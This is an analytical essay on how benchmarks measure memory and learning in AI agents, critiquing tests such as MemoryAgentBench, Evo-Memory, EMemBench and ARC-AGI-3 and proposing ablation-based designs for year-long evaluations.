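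The patients show that good scores on tests of single abilities do not guarantee everyday competence. Inferring incompetence from a low score is also risky, as GPT-5 scored zero for storage but was useful for many tasks. Burnell and colleagues say researchers still need to establish how each faculty relates to performance in real work, and they recommend testing a system on the actual job before deploying it. If it fails, tests of single abilities can help explain why. An agent might pass separate tests of reading, reasoning and recall, which all include instructions, and still delete the code for the old file format because on the job it had to realise without being told that there was something to recall.

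## What existing tests of memory and learning measure

In most memory benchmarks for language models, the system reads or stores some text and then answers questions about it. Learning benchmarks supply examples or a series of tasks and then measure how well the system performs. A good score on either kind of benchmark can have several causes, including a long context window, good search software and the model's prior knowledge.

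### Questions about past events

*Assessing Episodic Memory in LLMs with Sequence Order Recall Tasks* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2024) adapts a task that psychologists use to study memory for order. The system gets two passages of 20 or 50 words from a book and must pick the one that came first. The test has about 36,000 pairs of passages from nine books that had recently entered the US public domain, so models were less likely to have trained on them. Without access to the books, every model scored below 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

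For a human comparison, the researchers recruited 155 members of Goodreads, a website for readers, who had recently finished Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. On average they took the test 7.5 days after finishing. They were right about 64 per cent of the 50-word pairs, and about 76 per cent of those more than 25,000 words apart. To see how much they remembered, suppose that a reader either remembers the order or guesses:

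accuracy = share remembered + (1 − share remembered) / 2

An accuracy of 64 per cent then means that readers remembered the order of 28 per cent of the pairs, and an accuracy of 76 per cent means they remembered the order of 52 per cent.

Models scored up to 95 per cent when the relevant excerpt was in their context window, where they could look up the answer. The best model's score fell to 79 per cent with excerpts of 10,000 words or more, even though the text still fitted in its window. Models that relied on text retrieval scored only 55 to 67 per cent, partly because the software ordered passages by relevance instead of by their place in the book. One small model scored about 90 per cent when the software found the right passages and kept them in order.

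Training two small models on the books did not measurably help, but the training method weakens this result as evidence against learning in the weights. The researchers cut the books into chunks of 5,000 words, so a model never saw passages from different chunks together and could have learned their order only from clues such as the plot.

The model scores are out of date, since current models can hold a whole novel in context. The human half of the experiment is still unusual in testing memory after a delay of days. Doing well with the text in context shows only that a model can find two passages and compare their positions.

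*Episodic Memories Generation and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Huet, Ben Houidi and Rossi, 2025) tests models with questions about a book that a language model wrote for the benchmark. The book is about 103,000 tokens long, and each of its 200 chapters describes an event with a date, a place, a main character and something that happened. Some questions match one event or none, and others match several because people and places recur. For example, a question may ask for everyone who took part in events at a given place, or where a given character was last seen.

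A language model compares each answer with the known facts. The score, called F1, combines precision (how many of the system's answers are right) with recall (how many of the right answers it found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If four events match and the system lists three events, two of which are correct, its precision is 0.67, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.57. The table gives average scores by the number of matching events. All three models date from 2024.

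| System | None | One | Two | Three to five | Six or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole book in context | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with text retrieval | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o mini after fine-tuning | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

Huet and colleagues trained the fine-tuned model on the questions about single events together with their answers, so its score of 0.83 on those questions mostly shows that it memorised the answers. It could not combine the same events into a longer list, and when a question matched no event, it always made up an answer. Like the networks in DeepMind's experiments on latent learning, it could use the information in its weights only in the form in which it had learned it.

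A high score in one column can also be misleading. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 0.97 when no event matched and 0.05 when one event did, presumably because it often answered that there was nothing to report.

The benchmark covers when, where, who and what, but not why. Huet and colleagues generated the chapters independently, so no event causes another. If the software engineer's March meeting were a chapter, a system could get full marks for the date, the people and the decision without knowing about the customer whose machines needed the old file format. Their main comparison includes no human readers, so it doesn't show whether a score of 0.6 is good or bad for a single reading of a 200-chapter book.

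Later work uses the same material to compare memory software. *Beyond Fact Retrieval* (2025) tests a retrieval method on the 200-chapter book and on a 2,000-chapter version that is over a million tokens long.

### A separate memory for events

*ARTEM* (Tan, Subagdja and Tan, 2026) used the 200-chapter book to test a language model with its own store for single events, which is close to what Shane Legg had in mind. The model extracts the time, place, people and content of each chapter. A separate network then stores these as one entry, with a channel for each. To answer a question, the network returns only entries that match every cue closely enough. If none do, the system can report that it has no such memory.

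The evaluation's four tasks require the system to find events from partial cues, recognise when it has no matching memory, identify the most recent of several events, and recall events in chronological order. The last column gives the best score among ordinary language models with the book in context.

| Task | Memory network alone | ARTEM | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall from partial cues | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 (Gemini 2 Pro) |
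| No matching memory | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 (o1-mini) |
| Most recent event | 0.54 | 0.66 | No comparable score |
| Chronological order | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.29 (Gemini 2 Pro) |

ARTEM recalled events about as well as Gemini 2 Pro did by reading the book. Its large advantage is in putting events in chronological order, but that comparison has two problems. First, ARTEM stores a date with every event and its software sorts them, which an ordinary database can also do. Second, the scoring formula that Tan and colleagues give doesn't include order, so ARTEM's score of 0.59 shows only that it found many of the right events. GPT-4o scores 0.20 on this task but between 0.53 and 0.60 when it may list several events in any order. The 0.20 therefore probably does depend on order, in which case the two systems were scored differently.

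The formula is also lenient about extra answers. It calculates precision by dividing the number of correct answers by the length of the system's list or the true list, whichever is shorter. A system that gave ten answers to a question with four correct ones would get full marks if all four were among the ten. It would lose marks for extra answers only on questions with no matching event.

ARTEM also answered only 548 of the 600 questions. Tan and colleagues discarded 50, most of which involved many events, because they exceeded a 512-token limit. Two more failed because of faulty output. If all 52 had scored zero, ARTEM's overall average would have fallen from 0.69 to 0.63. The design seems good at avoiding invented memories, but it is unclear whether it recalls more than a current model with a long context, because the models it beat are from 2024 and early 2025.

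### Remembering one's own actions

In all of these tests, the system reads about events that happened to someone else. *EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead tests agents on what they did in games they played themselves. The agents played 15 text adventures and a survival game with images, for up to 200 steps, and software generated about 80 questions from the record of each game. For example, a question might ask how many wooden swords the agent had at step 120, or whether it ran low on food before it first collected wood. Some questions asked when the agent had done something that it never did.

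The best system on the text games answered 51.9 per cent of the questions correctly, and the best on the survival game answered 43.8 per cent. Eleven people also played the text games. They answered 23.2 per cent correctly from memory. With the record of the game in front of them, they answered 65.6 per cent correctly when they had one minute for each question and 71.6 per cent when they had three.

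The researchers treat people's score with the record available as the fairer reference. By that standard, the agents are still worse than people at searching a complete record and combining what they find. The comparison with people working from memory doesn't show that the agents have better episodic memory, because hardly anyone tries to remember how many swords they had at a particular step, and the researchers acknowledge that many questions exceed ordinary human memory.

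Scores on each type of question matter as much as the average. With the game record in its context, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 76.7 per cent of simple factual questions and 46.9 per cent of questions about events that never happened. With a memory program called Mem0, the figures were 43.4 and 92.1 per cent. Mem0 may have kept so little that the model often had good reason to deny that something had happened.

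Results do not carry over well between tests either. Memory software improved answers to questions about time by 17 to 35 points on LoCoMo, an older benchmark of very long conversations, but the same methods reduced accuracy on such questions by 7 to 14 points on the games. A conversation usually contains facts that the software can look up and arrange by session, while the software easily loses the order of individual moves when it condenses a game.

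### Learning from examples

*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) presented MemoryAgentBench, which scores test-time learning separately from retrieval. The system receives a long text in pieces, each with an instruction to memorise it. The retrieval questions are about documents, conversations and novels. In the main learning tests, the pieces contain labelled examples, such as bank customers' messages, each with one of 77 labels, and the system then has to label new messages. In another learning test, it has to recommend films after reading thousands of remarks about films.

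The table gives average scores out of 100.

| System | Retrieval | Test-time learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, text in context | 49.2 | 48.6 |
| GPT-5 mini, text in context | 74.4 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4o mini with keyword search | 60.5 | 44.5 |
| GPT-4o mini with HippoRAG-v2, a graph retrieval system | 65.1 | 35.8 |
| GPT-4o mini with MIRIX, which can search repeatedly | 47.5 | 24.1 |

Replacing the model with a newer one raised the retrieval score by 25 points and left the learning score unchanged. Adding graph retrieval to the older model raised its retrieval score by 16 points and lowered its learning score by 13. This is good evidence that a benchmark should score retrieval and learning separately. Search works well when a single passage contains the answer, but a labelling scheme is easier to learn from all the examples. In the labelling tests, a search that returns ten pieces of about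 4,000 tokens each gives the model about 40,000 of some 103,000 tokens.

The exact tie between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini means less than it seems to, because the average combines a test on which both models did well with one on which both did badly. GPT-5 mini scored 84 at labelling and 13 at recommending films, while GPT-4o mini scored 82 and 15.

A good learning score shows that a system can use many examples from a long history. It doesn't show how much the system improved, since the system may have known how to sort messages sent to a bank before seeing the examples. The system also doesn't practise or find out which of its answers were wrong. CL-bench is similarly narrow, since it tests only in-context learning.

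### Learning from a series of tasks

Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025), in *Evo-Memory*, came closer to learning on the job by turning existing benchmarks into streams of tasks. For each task, the agent goes through the same cycle:

1. It searches its memory for useful experience from earlier tasks.
2. It puts what it found into its context window and attempts the task.
3. It receives feedback, usually on whether it was right.
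4. It updates its memory with the task, its answer and the feedback.

The weights stay fixed throughout. Because the same model also attempts the tasks without the memory, the comparison shows whether experience helps.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.54 on tests of knowledge, mathematics and tool use without memory, and 0.59 with the simplest new method, which retrieves similar past tasks. A more elaborate method, which also reorganises its memory while working, reached 0.58. Supplying the most recent tasks instead of similar ones gave 0.56, so most of the gain seems to come from finding relevant experience. Memory can also lower the average, which fell to 0.48 with a method that stores reusable workflows.

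The gains varied greatly by subject. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, retrieving similar tasks raised the score from 0.55 to 0.70. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, the score stayed at 0.17. Experience with one contest problem may help little with the next, whereas a model can reuse a method for a type of science question or a software tool.

This is stronger evidence of test-time learning than the labelling tests provide, although the models tested are from 2024 and 2025. But an average over a whole stream doesn't show when the improvement happened. An agent that learned one useful trick after five tasks, then learned nothing more, could score as well as one that was still improving at the end. The test also gives the agent clear feedback, which the engineer often would not get. If she made a poor repair in March, people might not notice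 until the summer.

*EvoMemBench* (2026) compares six kinds of system, including long-context models, retrieval, and memories for procedures. *MemoryBench* (Ai et al., 2026) tests memory during continual learning with feedback from simulated users. Simulation makes it affordable to give feedback on thousands of cases, but real users are less consistent and often give no feedback.

Vending-Bench, from the company Andon Labs, tests longer stretches of connected work. An agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock and setting prices, and its score is the money it has at the end. The second version lasts a simulated year. Unlike in a set of separate questions, an early mistake can affect later decisions. But the score doesn't show whether an agent succeeded through memory or commercial skill. An agent that negotiated well with suppliers could earn more than one that remembered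 every past order, and both could make money without getting better at the job.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the harness

ARC-AGI-3 gives a system less help than any of these tests. It consists of unfamiliar interactive environments, similar to small puzzle games, and comes with no instructions. The system has to act, observe what changes, and work out the rules and the goal. People have solved all the environments. Prior knowledge of facts helps little, so a good score is evidence that the system learned something during the run.

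In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, which doesn't depend on the model's provider, and 99.9 per cent on one that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. The model was the same in both cases, so the 37-point gap comes from the software around it.

A likely explanation is that exploring an unfamiliar game produces a long record, and the system later needs what it discovered early on. If the harness drops or badly condenses those early discoveries, the model has to make them again or continue without them. The two totals don't prove this explanation, because context management can also affect how much of the model's earlier reasoning is kept and how clearly the context shows the current state of the game.

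Memory depends on the model as well as the harness, because the harness cannot work out the rules of a game and a weaker model might gain little from the same features. The game experiments by Li, Zhu and colleagues show how much the effect of memory software depends on the model it is paired with. The table gives the percentage of questions about text games that each model answered correctly with different memory software.

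| Model | Record in context | Mem0 | LangMem | A-MEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 49.7 | 36.3 | 48.8 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.9 | 41.4 | 42.2 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 40.8 | 35.2 | 49.0 | 51.4 |

A-MEM, which keeps linked notes, raised the weakest model's score by almost 11 points but made no measurable difference for the strongest. With A-MEM, the two smaller models scored slightly higher than GPT-5.1. Mem0 lowered the scores of all three models. The general pattern is clear, but small differences mean little because each system answered questions about its own game.

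A better model helps some memory systems more than others. When Hu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 mini, MIRIX's average score on four of the tests in MemoryAgentBench rose from 15.9 to 25.6, while that of keyword search rose only from 38.8 to 40.2. MIRIX relies on the model to decide what to store and look up, so it benefits from better judgement, whereas keyword search works the same way whichever model reads the results. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) uses the same benchmark to test frameworks for building agents on the memory they provide.

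A memory score therefore measures a model and its harness together. Astra's score on the standard harness is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, while the other score is a better guide to what a customer could get from the whole system. Neither is Astra's "real" score, just as how well the engineer remembers things depends on whether she has her notebook.

The ARC-AGI-3 result also supports the view that long contexts and notes are enough. Better context management raised Astra's score to nearly the maximum without changing its weights. However, the result only covers learning the rules of small games within a run.

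### Months of other work

Hardly any participants in these experiments, apart from the human readers of Agatha Christie, had to wait before answering. Waiting alone does not affect a model with fixed weights, because a stored file does not change with time. A long delay is difficult because of everything the system reads, stores and deletes in the meantime, so a simulated year tests memory over a long delay only if it includes enough other work.

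The histories in these benchmarks are short by that measure. A person might read or think 30,000 tokens a day, by Vladimir Nesov's estimate. At that rate, the generated book of 200 chapters corresponds to about three and a half days, and the longest history in MemoryAgentBench, with 1.44 million tokens, corresponds to 48 days. An agent could process that much text far sooner. Each history also contains only one kind of material, such as conversations about films, while the engineer's March meeting was followed by months of unrelated repairs, messages and other meetings.

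MemoryAgentBench includes a direct test of interference between old and new information. It gives the system a long list of numbered facts, some of which contradict earlier ones, and tells it to trust the fact with the higher number. GPT-5 mini correctly answered 78 per cent of the questions that required one fact, but only 28 per cent of those that required combining several. On the questions that required several facts, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 80 per cent in a 6,000-token version of the test and 14 per cent in a 32,000-token version.

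These are large drops for such a small amount of text, and newer models may well do better. But outdated information at work seldom has a serial number. The engineer has to know that the November proposal to delete the old file format is only a suggestion and doesn't override the March decision to keep it, even though it came later.

The largest gap in existing tests is that they don't measure whether skills last. Evo-Memory measures improvement during a stream of tasks, and ARC-AGI-3 measures learning during a run, but neither tests whether the system could still use what it learned after months of different work. The experiment with 114 months of web pages tested for forgetting over a long period, but not for the loss of skills an agent had gained in use.

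Google DeepMind called for new tests through a contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. The learning track offered $10,000 for each of the best two entries, and entrants could run their tests on a selection of leading models. But Burnell and colleagues accepted entries only from 17 March to 16 April 2026, so an entrant who began on the first day could not have tested what a system remembered six weeks after learning it.

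## How a test could tell the explanations apart

Suppose a company gives the software engineer's job to an AI system for a year, and in November the system deletes the code for the old file format. Perhaps nobody recorded the March decision. Perhaps the system had a note about it but never looked, or read the note and assumed that the newer proposal took priority. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), which proposes ways to evaluate agents, lists four conditions for memory to help. The information has to survive, and the system has to access it, use it, and get a better result by using it. The failure might also have nothing to do with memory, because a careless programmer would have deleted the code even on the first day.

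Success is just as hard to interpret. A system may keep the code because it remembers the decision, because it rarely deletes anything, or because someone pasted the meeting minutes into its instructions.

### Other reasons for a good score

A system may already know what the test is supposed to teach it. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks that take people one to four hours, the range in which the leading models were improving in 2025. The topics were public, so a developer could raise a model's time horizon, even unintentionally, by training on similar tasks.

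*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by building tests around details no model could have learned beforehand. In one test, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure column names, where prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it makes fewer. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses some public datasets but gives them neutral names, so an agent can't recognise one and apply a solution it already knows.

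The events may also still be in the context window. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) argues that strong scores often reflect pattern matching within the context or short-term reasoning rather than knowledge the system has accumulated. To rule this out, *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) clears the context between sessions, so an agent can carry over only what it saved.

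Even then, the score doesn't show how the saved material helped. Xue and colleagues ran each agent with and without access to what it had saved. Two agent frameworks using the same model, Hermes and nanobot, both gained 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the logs of what the agents saved and read gave better evidence for Hermes than for nanobot that the gain came from using memory as intended. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) lets each harness determine what to keep and scores the resulting professional work, so its results, like the ARC-AGI-3 scores, measure a model and its harness together.

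Extra attempts can also be mistaken for learning. In *XferAgent* (2026), agents went through the same 165 questions three times and updated their memories from feedback after each attempt. The share of questions they had solved at least once was 56 per cent after the first pass, 68 after the second and 75 after the third. Agents without memory solved 52 per cent. *XferAgent* acknowledges that this comparison does not control for repeated attempts. If the agents without memory had retried twice, each time solving a quarter of the questions they still had wrong, they would have reached 64 and then 73 per cent.

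Extra time has a similar effect. Qin and colleagues compared agents that carried their history from one machine learning task to the next with copies that started each task afresh. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the agents with a history led by an average of 24 points out of 100, but by the deadline they led by about 1. When the researchers compared the agents attempt by attempt instead of minute by minute, the advantage shrank for all five models and nearly disappeared for two. A history mainly helped agents reach a first working solution sooner or start with a better one, and in these tests a fresh agent with more time could largely catch up.

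Over a year, the company will probably also replace the model. Suppose the system scores 40 in January and 65 in December, after a switch to a newer model in June. If the newer model scores 58 without the history, it accounts for 18 of the 25 points gained, and the history accounts for the other 7. People who think that notes and new versions are enough can fairly count all 25 as improvement by the whole system. But to measure learning, the tester has to keep the model fixed or run the new one with and without the history.

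### An illustrative experiment

The following design is an illustration with invented numbers. The setting is a fictional company with its own products, customers, tools and file formats. A system works there for 300 sessions. It keeps notes, holds as much of its history in its context window as will fit, and updates its weights between sessions. The tester then runs the same tests on four copies of the system:

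- **Own history:** the copy has everything it kept from its 300 sessions.
- **Another system's history:** a different system did the same 300 sessions, and this copy gets its records and trains on them.
- **Irrelevant history:** the copy worked for 300 equally long sessions at a different fictional company.
- **No history:** the copy starts afresh.

All four copies get the same base model, tools, time and number of attempts. The tests cover recall of single events, kinds of task the system did often, new tasks that follow the same company conventions, and skills the system learned in the first 30 sessions and has not used since. The answers to the new tasks must differ from earlier answers, so that the system cannot copy those.

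Some tests of recall should be direct questions, such as why the team kept the old format, and others should be ordinary jobs, such as tidying up unused code, with no hint that there is anything to remember. The latent learning experiments on rats also gave no advance sign of what would matter later. In a version for agents, Xue and colleagues put the relevant information in the agent's store beforehand and design the task so that an agent that doesn't check the store will give a plausible wrong answer. Access to the store raised scores on these tasks by only 0.05 to 0.11 across seven models, compared with 0.23 to 0.37 on tests of remembered facts and preferences. Agents without access already scored higher on these tasks than on the other tests, which left less room to improve, but even with access no model scored above 0.71.

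The gain from experience is:

gain = score with own history − score with irrelevant history

| Test | Own history | Another system's | Irrelevant | None | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single events | 70 | 68 | 5 | 5 | 65 |
| Repeated kinds of task | 75 | 62 | 50 | 45 | 25 |
| New tasks | 58 | 55 | 50 | 45 | 8 |
| Old skills | 62 | 57 | 50 | 45 | 12 |

Asawa and colleagues calculate gain by subtracting the score of the same system without any history, which would make the gain on repeated tasks 30 instead of 25. The extra 5 points come from general practice, such as learning to use the harness, which the system could have got at any company. In one experiment, Qin and colleagues gave agents summaries of earlier work on related tasks, summaries from an unrelated series, or nothing. For two of the four models they discuss, the related and unrelated summaries improved the final result by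 similar amounts. If they had compared related summaries only with nothing, they might have credited the whole improvement to relevant experience. They used one series of forecasting tasks, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Subtracting the score with an irrelevant history can mislead in the other direction, because irrelevant material may distract the system. If the system scored 45 with its own history, 35 with an irrelevant one and 45 with none, this subtraction would give a gain of 10 even though its experience had not helped. The tester therefore needs to compare the first score with both of the others.

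The score for old skills shows how much the system knows at the end, but not how much it has forgotten. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* suggests a retention ratio like the one Reynolds proposes, but calculated from gains instead of raw scores. If the gain on these skills was 30 points after session 30 and is 12 now, the system has kept 40 per cent of it. The paper recommends this ratio only when the first gain is above zero, because otherwise the system had learned nothing that it could forget. Weight updates at either company could also have damaged skills the system had before it started, such as general programming, so the right comparison for those skills is the copy without a history.

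The score with another system's history separates the benefit of having information from the benefit of having done the work. In the table, the system recalls events almost equally well from another system's records, but it is 13 points better at repeated tasks after doing them itself. Real results could go either way. *EpiCon* (2026) reports that experience stored by one model improved a different model's scores by an average of 3.2 points over eleven benchmarks, so some experience transfers. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes Atari experiments in which one network played while an identical network trained on exactly the same stream of experience. But the passive network generally failed to learn the games adequately, and on average the two disagreed about the best move in more than three-quarters of situations.

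A real experiment would also need many test questions. With 100 questions in each condition, chance could easily produce the 8-point gain on new tasks, because the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is about 14 points. With 1,000 questions, the margin falls to about 4 points.

### Removing notes, context or weight updates

The gain shows how much experience helped, but not where the system stored what it learned. To find out, the tester can remove one store just before the test and see which scores fall. The table gives the results we would expect from a successful system under each view. "Notes" includes any separate memory for events, even one built into the network.

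| What the tester removes | Separate episodic memory | Learning in the weights | Long contexts and notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and other stored records | Recall of events collapses; most skills survive | Little change | Recall and skills both fall, except for what is still in context |
| Everything in the context window | Little change, because the system can retrieve events again | Little change | Loss of whatever the notes left out |
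| Weight updates since session 1 | Events survive; skills fall | Recall and skills both collapse | No change |

Removing notes is fairly simple. A tester can also let the system read old notes but not write new ones, or write new notes but not read old ones. Comparing these cases shows whether the problem is in recording information or using it. Resetting the weights means restoring a copy saved before session 1. Asawa and colleagues did not test systems that learn by changing their weights, so their results cannot be used to fill in the last row.

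A system may also keep the same information in two places. If the reason for the March decision is both in a note and in the weights, removing only one won't change the answer, and the tester might wrongly conclude that neither matters. The tester therefore has to test every combination of removals, which means eight versions of the system, including the intact one.

A tester can also change a stored item instead of deleting it, as Xue and colleagues propose for future work. Suppose the tester edits the March note to name a different customer. If the system then gives the new name, the answer came from the note; if it gives the old name, the information must also be stored somewhere else. This kind of check is much easier with files than with weights. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) studies an agent that keeps all its knowledge in one folder of notes and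 programs, so researchers can count directly what it retained and what it reused in a new game. The paper also reports that outdated notes made the agent's later performance worse.

The results may not match any single column. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) compared agents that operate software through its screen. The agents did better when procedures and facts about the current state were kept in context, and when general lessons and ways of finding things on the screen were stored in the weights. If other work is similar, each view may be right about some of what a system has to learn.

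A larger limitation is that removing a store shows only what this particular system relies on. An agent built around notes will fail without them even if weight updates would have worked better. To compare the views, the tester would build several systems from the same base model and give each the same 300 sessions and amount of computation. One would have notes and a long context, one only weight updates, and one both a store of events and weight updates. If the system with notes kept up with the others on all four tests as its history grew, that would be strong evidence for the third view. People who favour learning in the weights would expect it to fall behind on repeated and new tasks, and people who want a separate episodic memory would expect the system with only weight updates to fail on single events.

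The tester should also include a version that keeps its complete history in context for as long as it fits. Asawa and colleagues found that the best version of this simple method beat all the dedicated memory systems they tried. If a memory system can't beat it, the test hasn't shown that the system's way of organising the past is useful, though the system may still be cheaper.

### The cost of a year-long comparison

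None of this needs human participants, because the gain compares a system with copies of itself. People are necessary only to find out whether the system learns as much in a year as they do. With 20 tasks, three experts for each and 2,000 hours of work at $100 an hour, their pay alone would come to:

20 × 3 × 2,000 × $100 = $12 million

One of the main contributors to METR's time-horizon paper calls this kind of human testing "super expensive" even for METR's much shorter tasks. And $12 million would buy only a rough answer. If a system completed 10 of the 20 tasks, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent.

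The experts would also need at least a year, and by then the tested model would be out of date. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that a model stays at the top of the organisation's capabilities index for a median of about seven weeks. Testers could still reuse the human results for later models if the tasks stayed secret. The bigger difficulty is deciding what a year-long task should include. The same METR author notes that most projects that take people months involve working with others, so it is unclear whether a system with a three-year horizon would have to work alone or could get the feedback a manager normally gives. Testers would have to decide this in advance and give people and systems the same amount of help.

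### Shorter substitutes

In the 2025 discussion of Gwern Branwen's argument about frozen weights, a METR researcher suggested taking tasks of about an hour from projects that last hours or days and seem to depend heavily on planning. These tasks could show whether a system is bad at planning even when the task is short. Paying three experts $100 an hour to work on each of 20 tasks would cost only $6,000. The method works less well for testing memory, because the instructions would either reveal the March decision or leave an outsider no way to know about it.

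A variation would avoid this problem by giving the same short task to two people who are equally good at the work in general, one who has spent a year on the project and one who is new to it. The difference in their performance would show how much the year of experience helps, and the company has already paid for that year. Testers could then run the system with and without its own history of the project and compare the two differences. A single pair of people would prove little, but testers could afford to repeat the comparison on 20 projects.

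Compressed simulated time is more promising for studying the systems themselves, if the simulation includes enough other work. At 30,000 tokens a day, a year of 250 working days is 7.5 million tokens. Asawa and colleagues' sequences contain only tens of problems, and they warn that longer ones would cost more and be harder to check. A full run already cost about $8 to $63, depending on the system. The simulation also has to include changes of plan, interruptions and customers who contradict themselves, or the system might succeed only because the simulated work is too orderly. People can't do a year's work in a week, so this method can't directly compare the systems with people.

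Testers also can't safely assume that a trend in a short simulation will continue. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* reports an experiment in which a model with the memory program Mem0 answered the same 50 questions after progressively longer histories. Compared with its score without any history, the model scored 7 points higher after 64 training dialogues, 10 points lower after 128, and 14 points lower after 256. Testers who stopped at 64 would have concluded that experience helped. The experiment covered only one memory program and one small model, but it shows that testers have to measure the gain several times as the history grows.

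Records of real deployments include the messy details that simulations lack, but they have no comparison run of the same job without the system's history. Over a year, the model, the harness and the work will also all have changed. A company could partly fix this by saving dated copies of the notes and any changed weights. It could then rerun November's tasks with January's notes, or with an entry from March removed, and compare the results. It would also have to restore November's files and tools, and it could not rerun conversations with real customers.

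Shane Legg described a different kind of test to Patel in 2023. He would first give a system a very broad set of tests at human level, then invite people to look for things that people can typically do and the system can't. If they tried hard and found nothing, he would conclude that the system was probably an AGI. He accepted that some undiscovered gap might remain, but thought it wouldn't matter in practice.

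This search could find weaknesses that no test designer had thought of, and it needs no year-long human baseline, because everyone knows that an employee can usually remember why the team made an important decision. However, some failures appear only after months of work, so trying a new system for an afternoon would not reveal them. The searchers would need access to systems with long histories, and would need to know those histories well enough to ask about something that happened once and did not seem important at the time. When they found a failure, they could rerun it with the missing information in the context window. If the system then succeeded, it had been unable to remember or find the information. If it still failed, the problem was in how it used the information.
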